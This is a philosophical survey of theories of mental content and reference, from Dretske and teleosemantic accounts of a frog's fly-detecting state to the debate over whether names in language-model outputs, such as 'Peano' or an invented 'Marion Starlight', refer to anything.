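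Siantonas developed this proposal as a middle course between Williamson's view and Robert Williams's view that the correct interpretation makes a person as rational as possible. Williams's rule considers what people do as well as what they believe, and he tries to stay mostly neutral about what rationality requires. The rule gives no extra weight to the man's learning a lot about Smith, since a reasonable mistake can be just as rational as knowledge. But for the same reason, it isn't obvious that the rule favours Jones.

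Williamson thinks rationality depends too little on a person's surroundings to settle what she is thinking about. Siantonas defends Williams with a case in which Suzy believes from what she sees that a chair is red, and irrationally ignores what John tells her. On one interpretation she is thinking about a red chair, and on another about a blue one. Ignoring John is irrational on both interpretations, but her belief is a rational response to what she sees only on the first. The reply works because it counts the actual source of a belief as part of what makes the belief rational. So the causal link that helped Williamson with Emanuel also helps Williams here.

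The last change is to weigh beliefs instead of counting them. Jackman measures the weight of a belief by how entrenched it is. One belief is more entrenched than another if the speaker would keep it and give up the other on learning that one of the two was false. If we tell the man that the person with the rake isn't the person he met at the market, he will surely give up "Jones is raking leaves" and keep "Jones was at the market", even after watching Smith all afternoon. If we tell Marco Polo at eighty that the sailors had meant somewhere else, he will probably keep "Madagascar is this island" and give up what they told him about the place. Weighing the beliefs picks out the right bearer in both cases. It would also have done so when Marco Polo first arrived, because he was still ready then to admit that he had landed in the wrong place.

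One could object that the man gives up "Jones is raking leaves" because "Jones", as he uses it, already stands for the butcher, so his willingness to give up the belief can't explain what the name stands for. A defender of weights would need an independent account of why people revise their beliefs as they do. But weighting doesn't require knowledge. Jackman proposes it for a principle about truth, and it handles Emanuel's case too. If someone told Emanuel that no single woman was standing in front of him and had also led the life he described, he would presumably trust his eyes and give up the life story. His one true belief about Celia would then outweigh the forty that happen to be true of Elsie.

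## Accounts of content that do without knowledge

Jackman's weights don't require knowledge, but they require a speaker who would give up some sentences before others, and a frog has no sentences. When something small and dark moves in front of a frog, cells in its visual system respond and its tongue shoots out towards the object. The object is usually a fly, which the frog eats, but the frog also snaps at a black plastic pellet if an experimenter flicks one past it.

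Call the response in the visual system R. The frog is mistaken about the pellet if R represents that a fly is there or that food is there, but right if R represents only that something small, dark and moving is there. Philosophers have argued over this example for decades because it is one of the simplest cases in which a state inside an animal seems to stand for something outside it. Many who explain content without appealing to knowledge start with such simple cases and hope to extend their explanation to human thought.

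### Errors that turn into truths

Suppose that R represents whatever causes it. Flies and pellets both cause it, so R means that a fly or a pellet is there, which is true when a pellet goes by. Anything else that causes R in the frog also becomes part of its content, so R is never false. Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem. It also arises for people. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, Joan sees a small fox and believes that it is a cat. If small foxes are among the causes of such beliefs, she believes that a cat or a small fox is there, and she is right.

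Martínez (2025), in *Mental Representation*, remarks that nobody has ever held such a simple theory, but takes from it the lesson that causes and correlations connect a state with too many things, so a theory needs a further ingredient to pick out the right ones. For Williamson, that ingredient is knowledge.

### Dretske on information

Fred Dretske began by making the connection itself more exact. In Dretske (1983), *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, a signal r carries the information that a thing s is F if and only if

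P(s is F | r, k) = 1 and P(s is F | k) < 1,

where k is whatever the receiver already knows about the possibilities. A fuel gauge carries the information that there is petrol in the tank only if, given the reading, there is certain to be some. The connection must also be lawful. If your phone happens to ring whenever a stranger dials his sister, the ringing tells you nothing about the stranger.

Dretske requires a probability of 1 for several reasons. If 0.9 were enough, a signal that made it 0.91 probable that a thing is red and 0.91 probable that it is round would carry both pieces of information. But it might not carry the information that the thing is both red and round, since the probability of that might be only 0.82. Information would also be lost as people passed messages on, because the chances of error would accumulate. And if someone draws a ball from a bag of 94 red balls and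 6 white ones, you can't know from the contents of the bag that the ball is red, so it would be odd to say that you have the information that it is.

Suppes, in *Probability and information*, thinks the requirement is a mistake. An obvious worry is that no signal ever meets it, since the spring in the gauge could always break. Dretske replies that we work out these probabilities while holding certain conditions fixed, including that the spring is sound. He calls these channel conditions, and admits that there is something pragmatic about which ones we hold fixed.

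Dretske then defines perceptual knowledge as belief caused by information. Suppose a friend has agreed to knock three times, pause, and knock three times more. You know that your friend has arrived if that pattern makes you believe it, but not if any knock would have done so. Dretske left reasons and justification out of the definition partly to allow that a frog could know things.

Beliefs need a different treatment because, unlike information, they can be false. For Dretske, the content of a belief is the information that structures of its type were developed to carry. Blue ink on a map means water even where a careless mapmaker has used it for dry land. Similarly, a child who learns what a bird is from examples and corrections develops an inner structure that responds to the information that something is a bird. If she later sees an aeroplane and says "bird", she has produced another instance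 of that structure, which represents the aeroplane as a bird.

The theory also explains why a child who has learned to recognize water has a concept of water and not of oxygen. Every signal that something is water also carries the information that it contains oxygen atoms. But she doesn't respond in the same way to rust or air, so her training hasn't made her sensitive to oxygen.

On Dretske's account, knowledge and content both come from information, and neither explains the other. His definition of information does mention what the receiver already knows (k), but he says we can remove this by applying the definition again to that earlier knowledge. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his later version leaves out k and keeps only the channel conditions.

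The account of the child's concept doesn't apply to R as it stands, because no teacher corrected the frog. The information R carries doesn't determine R's content either. In a pond with pellets, R carries the information that something small, dark and moving is there, but not that a fly is there. In a pond without pellets, R may carry both pieces of information.

### What the frog's eye is for

To allow for error without a teacher, Dretske later turned to biological function. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping explains why animals have hearts. A heart that doesn't pump is therefore malfunctioning, but a silent one need not be. Teleosemantics is the view that functions of this kind fix content. If R has the function of indicating flies, it can fail to do so, just as a heart can fail to pump. The function may come from natural selection or from learning. Martínez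 describes teleosemantics as by far the most popular and active approach to the problem. Mallory's *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings* applies a theory of this type to the numerical representations of words in artificial networks.

It is often unclear exactly what a thing's function is. For example, some bacteria that are harmed by oxygen contain tiny magnets, which guide them down into mud where there is little oxygen. A bar magnet held nearby can guide them up into water with enough oxygen to kill them. If the function of the bacteria's magnets is to indicate water without oxygen, they have misrepresented where it is, but if their function is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, they have worked perfectly.

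Ruth Millikan looks at the mechanism that uses a representation, which she calls its consumer. R's consumer is the machinery that controls the frog's tongue. On the past occasions when snapping helped frogs survive, R had to correspond to food for the snapping to work in its usual way, so on her account R means that there is frog food at that place. One objection is that the food also had to be free of infection, with no crow nearby. Millikan replies that the frog's eye receives no signs of infection or crows, so it can't have the function of reporting their absence. This reply may not be enough, because where most flies are healthy, a small dark moving shape is a fairly good sign of healthy food too.

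Karen Neander looks instead at what the visual system evolved to respond to. Past frogs did better because their eyes responded to small dark moving things, which were often nutritious. But no frog's eye has ever responded to nutrition itself, so selection can't have favoured the eye for doing that. On her theory, R means that something small, dark and moving is there. The eye also responds to light from the fly, but only as a means of responding to the thing the light comes from. Neander uses this asymmetry to explain why R isn't about light.

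In *Representation in Cognitive Science*, Shea (2018) bases the content of R on both how R is used and how it arises. He starts with an outcome, in the frog's case catching flies, that an animal produces reliably in varied conditions and that evolution, learning or the animal's own survival has helped to preserve. The content of R is the condition whose correlation with R most directly explains how the frog achieves that outcome. R correlates more closely with a pattern on the retina than with flies, but the pattern helps to explain how the frog catches flies only because it correlates with them. Shea's theory doesn't determine whether the content is "fly" or "flying nutritious object", so he calls it "flyish".

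Other philosophers hold that R represents flies as a natural kind, since being a fly explains why smallness, darkness, movement and food value go together. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* combines an idea of this sort with Millikan's theory. The table applies each view to three things a frog might snap at. (Some frogs with brain damage do try to catch their own limbs.)

| View | What R represents | Black pellet | Small dark moth | Frog's own leg |
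|---|---|---|---|---|
| Millikan | frog food | mistake | correct | mistake |
| Neander | something small, dark and moving | correct | correct | mistake |
| Shea | something "flyish" | mistake | no settled answer | mistake |
| Natural kind | a fly | mistake | mistake | mistake |

All four views allow for misrepresentation, so each avoids the simplest form of the disjunction problem. Fodor argued that the problem returns if the small, dark, moving things in the frog's history were all flies, and vice versa, because selection for catching flies would then equally be selection for catching small, dark, moving things. Shea answers that selection is a causal process, and that being small and dark never caused anything to nourish a frog.

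That is a good reply to Fodor, but it doesn't refute Neander, who bases content on what affects the eye rather than on what feeds the frog. Neander and Shea disagree partly about what content is supposed to explain. Neander wants contents that suit scientists who study how the animal's visual system picks out prey. Shea wants to explain why a frog goes hungry in a pond full of pellets, which is hard to do if R is true every time. Both aims are sensible, and the content of a state as simple as R may be too imprecise to satisfy only one of them. In animals that first register a thing's size and motion and then classify it as a fly, Shea assigns these contents to different states.

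Shea also gives an example against the natural-kind view. He imagines a rainforest frog that lays its eggs in small pools, nearly all of which are inside pitcher plants, and finds the pools by the look and smell of the plants. The plants explain why that look and smell go together, but the eggs would do just as well in a pool somewhere else. So he concludes that the frog represents water, not pitcher plants.

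A more general objection uses Davidson's example of Swampman, an exact duplicate of Davidson produced by a chance collision of particles. Swampman has no history of selection or learning, so on most of these theories he has no thoughts, even though Davidson's friends would notice nothing wrong. *The Dilemma of Ahistorical Teleosemantics* calls this by far the scariest threat to the approach. Some philosophers avoid it by defining a part's function by what the part contributes now. Shea accepts that Swampman starts without content, because content explains successful behaviour and Swampman hasn't yet succeeded at anything. Swampman then acquires functions as he lives and learns. This position is consistent, but most people who met Swampman in his first minute would think he was talking about something.

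### Inference and experience

Inferential-role theories hold that a representation's content depends on its place among the transitions a thinker is disposed to make between representations, rather than on the thinker's past. For example, a concept might be the concept of a dog partly because seeing a brown furry shape leads to it and it leads to expectations about barking.

R leads only to a snap, so on such a theory it has very little content, if any. A person who took the pellet for a fly could discover that it was plastic, infer that it wasn't a fly and withdraw her judgement. Her mistake would show up as a conflict among her own beliefs. The frog has no such beliefs and snaps again.

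Shea mentions two standard difficulties for explaining content by inferential role. If every inference counts, people who disagree about whether a docile dog is safe with children have different concepts of a dog. If only some count, a theorist has to say which, and they have to be ones that different people share. The permutation argument adds a third difficulty, because reassigning every name and predicate together leaves the pattern of inferences unchanged. Inferential role can therefore help explain how "dog" and "animal" are related, but something else must connect either word with dogs.

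Other theories derive content from conscious experience. How things look to someone determines how she represents them, and she misrepresents them if they aren't as they look. If the frog is conscious, a passing pellet presumably looks to it like a small dark moving thing, which it is, so R is correct. R would be false if a trick of the light made a speck appear where there was none. If frogs aren't conscious, R has no content on these theories.

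Shea thinks that intrinsic features of a person may fix what her experience is like, but he considers it more controversial that experience fixes content. If both claims are true, the women in the two duplicate kitchens have the same experience and represent the same thing, yet they are looking at different cups. Experience could then settle what each woman takes her cup to be like, but not which cup it is. Content may also determine what experience is like, in which case experience can't be the source of content.

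### What the frog could know

If Dretske is right that a frog can have knowledge, we could try to interpret R so that the frog knows as much as possible. Suppose R occurs a hundred times in a week, ninety-five times because of flies and five times because of pellets. If R means that something small, dark and moving is there, it is true all hundred times and could not easily have been false, so the frog gains a hundred pieces of knowledge. If R means that a fly is there, it is true ninety-five times, but the pellets are like the barn facades, so by the usual standard the frog gains no knowledge.

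"A fly or a pellet is there" also scores a hundred, so counting knowledge brings back the disjunction problem. It also implies that the experimenter could change what R means just by bringing more pellets. A defender might give extra weight to informative contents, or might follow Siantonas and ask what the frog is best disposed to know in ordinary conditions. The second suggestion helps, but it is natural to define ordinary ponds as those like the ponds where the frog's visual system evolved. Knowledge maximization would then rely on a theory of function to get the right answer.

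The channel claim does better because it requires only a reliable link of the sort Openshaw describes, and the frog's snap does depend on where this pellet is and how it is moving. So if R is about any particular thing, it is about the pellet, even if it represents the pellet as food. The channel claim therefore concerns which thing a state is about, while the theories of function concern what the state represents that thing as being.

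R may not be about any particular thing, though. On Millikan's and Shea's accounts, its content is only that there is food, or something flyish, at a certain place. The content would have been the same if a different fly had been there. A theory of singular thought may therefore not apply to the frog, just as it does not apply to the thought that some cup or other is in the cupboard.

### Representation without a knower

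Critics can still object to the view that all representation depends on knowledge. As you walk down a busy street, your visual system tracks the people around you and adjusts your steps, mostly without your noticing. Psychologists explain such abilities by states that represent positions and speeds. It would be strange to say that a group of cells knows where the kerb is. Shea argues that these states have content because of how the system produces them and uses them to guide behaviour, and that nothing inside the head needs to understand them.

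One reply is that the person knows, and that her visual states represent things because they help her to know. But a straight spoon in a glass of water looks bent even to someone who knows it is straight. Her visual system represents a bend, and she has no corresponding knowledge. One could reasonably say that the system's function is to give her knowledge and that it fails to do so here, but this is a form of teleosemantics.

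Another reply is that scientists speak of representation in the brain only for convenience. Martínez notes that if scientists choose the conditions under which a state counts as representing something, their theory describes what the state represents to them, not to the animal. But the frog in the pond of pellets goes hungry whether or not anyone describes it, and the mismatch between R and the world helps explain why.

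The argument is strong against a knowledge-based theory of all content but much weaker against one limited to judgement. In *The Elusive Role of Normal-Proper Function in Cognitive Science*, Egan points out that Neander's theory covers only low-level cognition that doesn't involve concepts. Shea also sets aside beliefs and conscious states, and says he doesn't know whether his theory will extend to them.

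Critics also object that knowledge presupposes content. Dretske, for example, defines knowledge in terms of belief, so he needs a separate account of what beliefs are about. A defender of the channel claim can avoid this circle by appealing to information instead of knowledge, since a fuel gauge can carry information without believing anything. The woman's judgement would then be about the cup because looking gives her information about it.

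Dretske's notion of information may still depend on knowledge. Whether a signal carries information depends on which possibilities we ignore, and Dretske says that these are the ones epistemologists call irrelevant alternatives when they discuss knowledge. His notion depends on knowledge if we can identify these possibilities only by asking what a person must rule out in order to know something, but not if biology or physics can identify them. Dretske's remark that the choice of what to ignore is partly pragmatic makes it harder to defend the view that biology or physics can do this.

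### Why one relation and not another

The main argument for bringing in knowledge is that rival theories can't explain why one relation to the world matters for reference and another doesn't. This is a fair objection to a bare causal theory, since the lamp and the potter are causes too. But it fails against teleosemantics, at least for simple states, because teleosemantics has an explanation as good as any the knowledge view offers. R's relation to flies matters because it explains how frogs feed themselves, and its relation to the retina matters less because it explains this less directly.

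The argument is stronger in cases where a creature can succeed without discovering what its success depends on. Paul Pietroski imagines creatures called kimus, who like the sight of red and climb a hill each morning to enjoy it. This keeps them away from the snorfs, predators who hunt in the valley at dawn, and evolution has preserved the kimus' response to red only for that reason. On Millikan's theory, the state that red produces in them represents an absence of snorfs. Yet a kimu might never have seen a snorf, and would walk into a crowd of them to reach a red flag.

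Millikan accepts the result, and Shea says he would too if kimus are as simple as frogs. He distrusts our intuitions because we tend to imagine the kimus having conscious experiences of red. His doubt is fair for very simple creatures. But suppose that villagers walk every day to a spring where they believe a god lives, and that the custom has lasted only because the spring keeps them alive. Their belief is about a god and not about drinking water, as anyone could learn by asking them. So a belief isn't always about what preserves it. For people who ask questions and correct each other, what they are trying to find out seems a better guide to what their beliefs are about.

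A theorist of function can say that the villagers' concepts of a god and of a spring acquired their contents separately, in other uses, and that the belief combines them. That is probably the right reply, but it needs an account of how individual concepts get their functions. Such an account is hardest to give for concepts that are new or that concern things with no effects on us, such as tomorrow. A woman who learned the name "Feynman" this morning can already wonder where he was born. Evolution cannot have given that name a function, and she has not been rewarded for using it, but she could learn the answer from other people.

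### Which views fit together

These considerations favour combining function and knowledge, which is consistent because the two would explain different things. Function could fix what the woman's visual states represent, for example that there is something white and rounded at a certain distance. Those states would then put her in a position to gain knowledge about one particular cup, and this would make her judgement a judgement about that cup. The view also removes the circularity that was a problem for acquaintance, since her perception would be directed at something before she knew anything. And it gives some help with predicates, which Dickie and Openshaw took for granted, since it is hard to see how selection could have favoured eyes for detecting whether a person's right-hand neighbour has red hair.

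The combination has drawbacks. If Swampman's visual states have no content, he can't gain knowledge of a cup by looking at it, and so can't refer to it. Shea also warns against assuming that a conscious thought simply inherits the content of the states underlying it, because those states get their contents from their roles in their own system. The view therefore still needs to explain how the woman's concept of being empty gets its content. Inferential role might provide part of the explanation, and this would be compatible with knowledge determining which objects her judgements are about.

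Dretske's position is an alternative to the view that content depends on knowledge. If information gives rise to both knowledge and content, we should expect people to be able to think about the things they can know about, but it wouldn't follow that the knowledge explains the thinking. Defenders of the knowledge view can accept this correlation, but they still have to argue that knowledge explains content.

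If all content depends on the thinker's knowledge, and knowledge requires belief, then R cannot misrepresent the pellet in a frog that believes nothing. Someone could deny that R represents anything, or allow that the frog has beliefs. But because much of the science of perception relies on states like R, it is more reasonable to give up the claim that all content depends on knowledge.

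## Whether the words of language models refer

A language model is a program that has learned from a large amount of text to predict the next word or piece of a word, and it writes by making such predictions repeatedly. If someone asks it where Giuseppe Peano worked, it may write "Peano taught at the University of Turin". Most readers would take this sentence to be about Peano, and true. But the theories discussed so far rely on what a thinker knows, sees or is disposed to believe, and it isn't obvious that a language model knows, sees or believes anything.

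Most of the debate is about whether the word "Peano" in a model's output refers to Peano, rather than whether the model itself does. The two can differ, since a name in a printed book refers to someone although the book isn't a speaker. If the name refers to nobody, a model's sentence "Peano taught in Turin" isn't true, and "Peano taught in Bologna" isn't false. In *On the referential capacity of language models*, Baggio and Murphy doubt that models' words refer, but they worry that if the words don't refer, people could assess a model's biography of Peano only through different readers' interpretations of it.

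### An octopus that has never seen a coconut

In 2020 Emily Bender and Alexander Koller compared a language model to a superintelligent octopus that learns English by eavesdropping on people on land. In Koch's retelling in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, the octopus comes to use "coconut" just as those people do. But it has never been on land and can't connect the word with coconuts, so Bender and Koller deny that it knows what the word means. They conclude that a system trained only on text can't learn meanings either.

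The permutation argument gives this some support, because a text-only system has access to the relations between words, and those relations fit many different assignments of words to things. However, Mandelkern and Linzen (2024) point out in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* that Bender and Koller were asking whether such a system could *learn* the connection between words and the world. Its words might have that connection even if the system could never discover it.

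Many current systems also take photographs as input, search the web, run programs and edit files. A system that receives a photograph of a coconut has a causal link to that coconut, much like that of a person who has only seen pictures of it. A system that renames a file and then reports what it did uses a word for something it has read and changed. A photograph reaches the network as a list of numbers, and a critic might say that it is therefore only more symbols, though the signals in a person's optic nerve don't look like coconuts either.

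So the octopus is a poor model of these systems, at least when they write about things they can inspect or alter. It is still relevant to what they write about Peano, who died in 1932, because a search for him mostly returns more text. But everyone now alive also depends on what others have said and written about him.

### Luke, the ants and Peano

Mandelkern and Linzen's argument starts from that similarity. They imagine a student, Luke, who has never heard of Peano until he reads a one-sentence article saying that Peano proved in 1931 that arithmetic is incomplete. (It was Kurt Gödel who proved this.) Luke texts the claim to a friend. At the same moment, ants at a picnic happen to trace the same words in the sand. Luke has said something false, but the ants have said nothing. The argument then runs:

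1. Luke's word "Peano" refers to Peano, because his message makes a false claim about Peano.
2. Luke has never encountered Peano and can't tell him from Gödel, and his only substantial belief about Peano is false.
3. So experience, true belief and the ability to discriminate aren't what makes the word refer. Its natural history does this, meaning the chain of uses that leads from Peano to the article and on to Luke.
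4. The texts that a model learns from contain words with the same kind of history.
5. So if the model's use of "Peano" continues that history in the right way, its word refers to Peano too.

The first three steps apply Kripke's cases of ignorance and error to Luke. The difficulty is in the words "in the right way". Mandelkern and Linzen think a model must belong to our speech community, or at least continue the community's use of the name as a member would. They say only that models appear to do so, because models use language in largely ordinary ways. In their 2023 preprint, they add that a model may belong to many speech communities at once, which could make its reference quite indeterminate. They expect the same of people on a smaller scale.

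They also describe Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber, where his only contact with the world is a screen that displays text and sends messages from his brain. He gradually learns to use it, and sends messages such as "Get me out of here!" Most people would agree that when he writes about Peano, he refers to Peano. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that isolation alone prevents reference. But Izzy is a human being who wants to leave and is trying to say so. A critic who thinks that models lack intentions can accept that Izzy refers and still deny that a model's words do.

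### Water and oxygen

In *Language Models and Externalism*, a 2025 reply, Ostertag argues that a word's history doesn't in general explain its reference, even for people. He relies on Peter Lipton's account of explanation, on which explaining why one thing happened rather than another requires citing a difference between them. For example, only people with untreated syphilis develop paresis, and most of them never do. If John has paresis and José doesn't, we can explain the difference by saying that only John had untreated syphilis.

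We can explain why our word "water" refers to H2O and not to XYZ, the liquid on Putnam's Twin Earth, by pointing out that H2O is in the word's history and XYZ isn't. But this doesn't explain why the word refers to H2O and not to oxygen, because every sample of water that people ever pointed to also contained oxygen.

Ostertag considers whether the difference could come from deference to experts. Perhaps ordinary speakers defer to chemists, who in scientific work use "water" only for pure samples of H2O and never for pure samples of oxygen. But chemists don't use the word so consistently. A chemist who asks for warm water to heat a reaction will accept the usual mixture of isotopes, but one studying the effects of isotopes may not. Ordinary speakers would have to defer to just the right uses, and it is hard to see how they could without any relevant beliefs or abilities.

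This shows that a causal history alone is not a complete theory of reference. The objection resembles the one about the lamp and the potter, and Dretske tried to meet it with his account of how a child learns the concept of water. But Mandelkern and Linzen don't need a complete theory. They need to explain how a word's reference passes from one user to the next, but can leave open how the word acquired it. The human word "water" already refers to water and not to oxygen, whatever explains this, and a model's word does too if it inherits the human word's reference.

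Ostertag's other objection draws on Kripke's claim that someone who picks up a name must intend to use it with the same reference as the person she heard it from. Ostertag concludes that models' words can in principle refer if models can have such intentions or if reference doesn't require them, but he doubts that either is true.

### Do words refer at all?

Baggio and Murphy object to the whole approach. They grant that causal histories may be relevant to names and to words like "water", but doubt that the history of "democracy" leads back to any object. What "here" and "us" refer to also depends on the speaker's situation, and it is unclear where a model is or whom its "us" would include. Models also don't process words as such. One of OpenAI's models splits "motionlessness" into "motion" and "lessness", and it is odd to suppose that "lessness" has a history of referential use.

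Baggio and Murphy also defend meta-internalism, the view that things outside a speaker's head may help determine what her word refers to, but her mental states determine which theory of reference is true of the word. In Luke's case, this might mean that his word gets its reference from its history only because he treats it as a name that others already use. Following Strawson, they go further and say that people, not words, refer. The letters on Luke's phone and the ants' trail give a reader exactly the same data, and the difference is in how the reader interprets them.

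To show that the histories of words don't matter, Baggio and Murphy ask whether anyone would draw philosophical conclusions from a model trained only on ant trails that happened to spell English sentences, however fluent it became. They think the answer is obviously no. Mandelkern and Linzen can agree, because on their view history matters, and this model's words would have no history connecting them with Peano, even though it would write the same sentences as an ordinary model. Baggio and Murphy have a harder time explaining the difference, since a reader would get the same data from both models.

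They suggest that a model's text about electrons can be about electrons without referring to them, in the sense that it has the subject matter it would have had if a person had written it. They mean this to let us call the text true or false. But if Peano's actual career can make a model's sentence "Peano taught in Bologna" false, then the sentence has most of what people wanted from reference, and the disagreement is partly about what "refer" means.

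### What joining a practice requires

Kripke requires speakers to intend to use a name as others do because he wants to exclude cases such as a gardener naming a hedgehog Napoleon.

Koch assumes that models have no intentions and argues that their words can refer anyway. He separates learning a name from using it later. People generally use names automatically, so he doesn't require an intention each time, only that the speaker hasn't decided to use the name differently. But when she first learns the name, something must ensure that her use will continue the earlier one. In people, this is the intention to use the name for whomever others use it for. Koch rejects the stronger requirement that she intend to refer to that particular person, because she would then have to know who the person is. In models, he thinks the design ensures that their use continues the earlier one, since their makers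 build them to use words as people used them in the texts the models learn from.

In *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, Green calls this claim about design needlessly controversial, because models learn words by placing them in a mathematical space according to how often they occur together, and people presumably don't. In *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?*, Koch replies that he meant only that models continue human practices with names, whatever the mechanism.

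That is a fair answer, but cases like the hedgehog can arise, although Koch also says that models are built to rule them out. Anyone can ask a model for a story about a hedgehog named Napoleon, and a system that imitates human usage will also imitate the human habit of giving old names to new things. At most, its design ensures that it uses "Napoleon" in the various ways people do. Something else has to determine which use is in play each time, and the surrounding text may be enough. Mandelkern and Linzen make a similar point about "Kim won't eat the kiwi". The neighbouring sentences usually show whether a fruit or a bird is meant, and a model's internal representations of the word also differ between the two senses.

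Others think the intention is necessary. Mallory argues that the machine's output is not connected to its training texts by any intentional repetition, so reading the output as meaningful is a useful fiction. *The outputs of LLMs are meaningless* argues similarly for the claim in its title, and denies that deference to human usage can replace intentions.

Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, give an example that counts against this. A page of a biography of Shakespeare comes loose and blows into a broken photocopier, which copies it. The word "Shakespeare" on the copy still refers to the poet, although nobody intended to make the copy. Lederman and Mahowald call this derivative reference, because it depends on the reference of an original that somebody wrote.

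Models also write sentences that nobody has written before, so the account has to cover more than exact copies. Lederman and Mahowald consider a program that picks single words at random from its training texts. Each word still refers, like a photocopied word, but if the program prints "Shakespeare was born in 1564", they judge that the string as a whole means nothing. They then imagine a program that takes a real sentence and replaces the name in it with another. If it prints "Barack Obama was born in 1564", the sentence is false and therefore meaningful. Unlike the random program, this one preserves the grammar of its input. Language models are similarly sensitive to whether their training texts make sense, since a model trained on gibberish would produce gibberish. The account also helps with "lessness", because a system that works with fragments can still reliably reproduce whole words.

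Two recent proposals also look for meaning outside the model. Wheeler (2025), in *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, argues that a model's outputs can be true or false because of its designers' intentions, though he denies that the names it uses belong to human chains of communication. Lederman and Mahowald raise a difficulty for any view that relies on designers' intentions. If one team builds a model to measure how probable sentences are and another builds the same model as a chatbot, it would be odd if only the second model's text meant anything. Pepp, in *Is LLM Meaning an Illusion?*, says that human words get their meaning partly from the speaker's beliefs and intentions and partly from the language, whereas a model's words get theirs entirely from the language.

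Pepp's view seems right for established names in ordinary contexts. It also fits her earlier example of the woman who talks by playing recordings, since the woman's intention can override a recorded word's history. If nobody has such an intention, the natural thing is to go by the word's history.

### Marion Starlight

A newly coined name has no earlier uses that could settle what it refers to. Lederman and Mahowald asked OpenAI's GPT-4 to choose a real historical figure, make up a new name for that person and give some facts. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who published a pamphlet against the French monarchy, joined the Committee of Public Safety and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but presumably nobody had ever used it for him. Lederman and Mahowald also propose a harder test, in which a model draws a new picture out of keyboard characters,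 names its parts and uses those names to describe it. The names would have nothing to refer to until the model drew the picture.

Human intentions might supply the reference in some other way. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière hold that models gain reference mainly when human trainers correct their answers, which gives them a standard of truth to meet. Lederman and Mahowald reply that models without this training also seem to write meaningful text. Another possible source is the person who typed the request, who may have intended the new name to refer to whoever the text described. But Lederman and Mahowald think the name would still have referred to Robespierre if a random process had produced the same request.

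They conclude that these cases are some evidence that models have beliefs, desires and intentions. They rely on interpretationism, according to which a system has such states if and only if attributing them to it explains its behaviour well. Anyone who accepts interpretationism has a way to meet Ostertag's condition. Without it the evidence is weaker, because a description, rather than an intention, might determine what the name refers to. Kripke allowed people to introduce a name by description, and Koch thinks that models could do so too. The text about Marion Starlight contains more than enough description to pick out Robespierre. Still, introducing a name seems to need an intention more than repeating a name does, so Koch's assumption that models have no intentions makes it harder to defend the claim that they can introduce names.

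### What the reader can learn

In *Making AI Intelligible* (2021), Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever also defend the view that machines' words refer because of their connections with the world. But they think existing theories of those connections have "crippling anthropocentric biases". In Kripke's account, for example, people name a baby, and later speakers intend to use the name for the same person. Cappelen and Dever try to remove the features that only human speakers have and keep a more general account of how a word's history gives it a reference.

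Cappelen and Dever need some way to decide which features to keep, and knowledge maximization helps them do this. As Lederman and Mahowald describe the view, the right way to attribute meaning to an output is the one that maximizes its *interpreter's* knowledge. Williamson's principle maximizes the speaker's knowledge instead, so it doesn't help if a model knows nothing. If we take "Peano" in a model's output to stand for Peano, we can learn where Peano taught, but if we take it to stand for Gödel, we learn nothing. The name "Marion Starlight" isn't a problem either, because readers learn most by taking it to stand for Robespierre.

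Lederman and Mahowald object that the view attributes meaning too widely. Suppose a species of frog evolved to croak only on nights before rain, with a croak that sounds like the English word "rain". People could learn about the weather from the croak, but the frog wouldn't be speaking English. This is a strong objection. *The outputs of LLMs are meaningless* also accepts that people can gain true beliefs and even knowledge from models' outputs, although it denies that the outputs mean anything. These claims are consistent, since people can also learn from smoke that there is a fire. What readers can learn may therefore help us choose between candidate referents once we know that a word refers, but it doesn't show that the word refers.

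### Peano and his invented pupil

Suppose a model writes "Peano taught at the University of Turin" and then "His pupil Ernesto Valdini edited his letters", but no such pupil existed.

The sentence about Turin is an easy case. The name has a long history that leads back to Peano. The model isn't acquainted with him in Russell's sense, but neither is anybody else alive, so the knowledge-of claim gives no reason to treat the model differently from us. For the other knowledge-based conditions, we can either suppose that the model has something like beliefs or apply the conditions to the sentences it tends to produce. Authors used records of Peano's career, and the model learned from what they wrote. If he had taught in Bologna, they would have written that, and the model would probably have written "Bologna". Openshaw requires this kind of reliable link, and it connects the sentence with Peano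 and not with Gödel. Peano is also the referent that maximizes knowledge, whether we count the model's knowledge or the reader's.

For "Ernesto Valdini", the theories again agree. The model may have put the name together from those of many different people, but no chain of uses leads back to a pupil of Peano's. Suppose that a real Ernesto Valdini runs a bakery in Genoa. He isn't the person in the sentence, for the reason Koch gives with the name "Buguhajorishka". If someone utters that name at random and it happens to belong to a stranger, she hasn't referred to the stranger. Nothing about the baker affected what the model wrote, so there is no reliable link to him either. If by some coincidence he had edited Peano's letters, a reader who believed the sentence would have been lucky and wouldn't have known it. Knowledge maximization leaves every candidate tied at zero and reaches the same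 verdict only with a further principle. ("Peano" keeps its reference throughout, which is why we can say that the model has credited Peano with a pupil he never had.)

The theories differ on cases between these two. The table compares what follows if a name's history determines what it refers to with what follows if reference requires a reliable link, as on a strict view like Dickie's.

| What the model writes | By the history of the name | By a reliable link |
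|---|---|---|
| A true sentence about Peano | Peano | Peano |
| A sentence about a pupil it invented | nobody | nobody |
| A made-up life of a real but obscure woman | the woman | nobody |
| Facts about Robespierre under a new name | nobody, unless the text itself introduces the name | Robespierre |
| Facts about a real pupil under a wrong name | nobody | the real pupil |

Suppose the obscure woman is a local historian mentioned on a few web pages. The model copies her name from those pages and adds three marriages and a conviction for fraud. On Dickie's view, the output would be about nobody, just as the biographer who gave Bourbaki seven wives was thinking about nobody. But the woman could rightly complain that the model had produced falsehoods about her, which she couldn't do if the name didn't refer to her. The history of the name gives the better answer here, that it does refer to her.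 A defender of the channel claim can agree by setting a lower standard, especially if the system can look her up and correct what it wrote.

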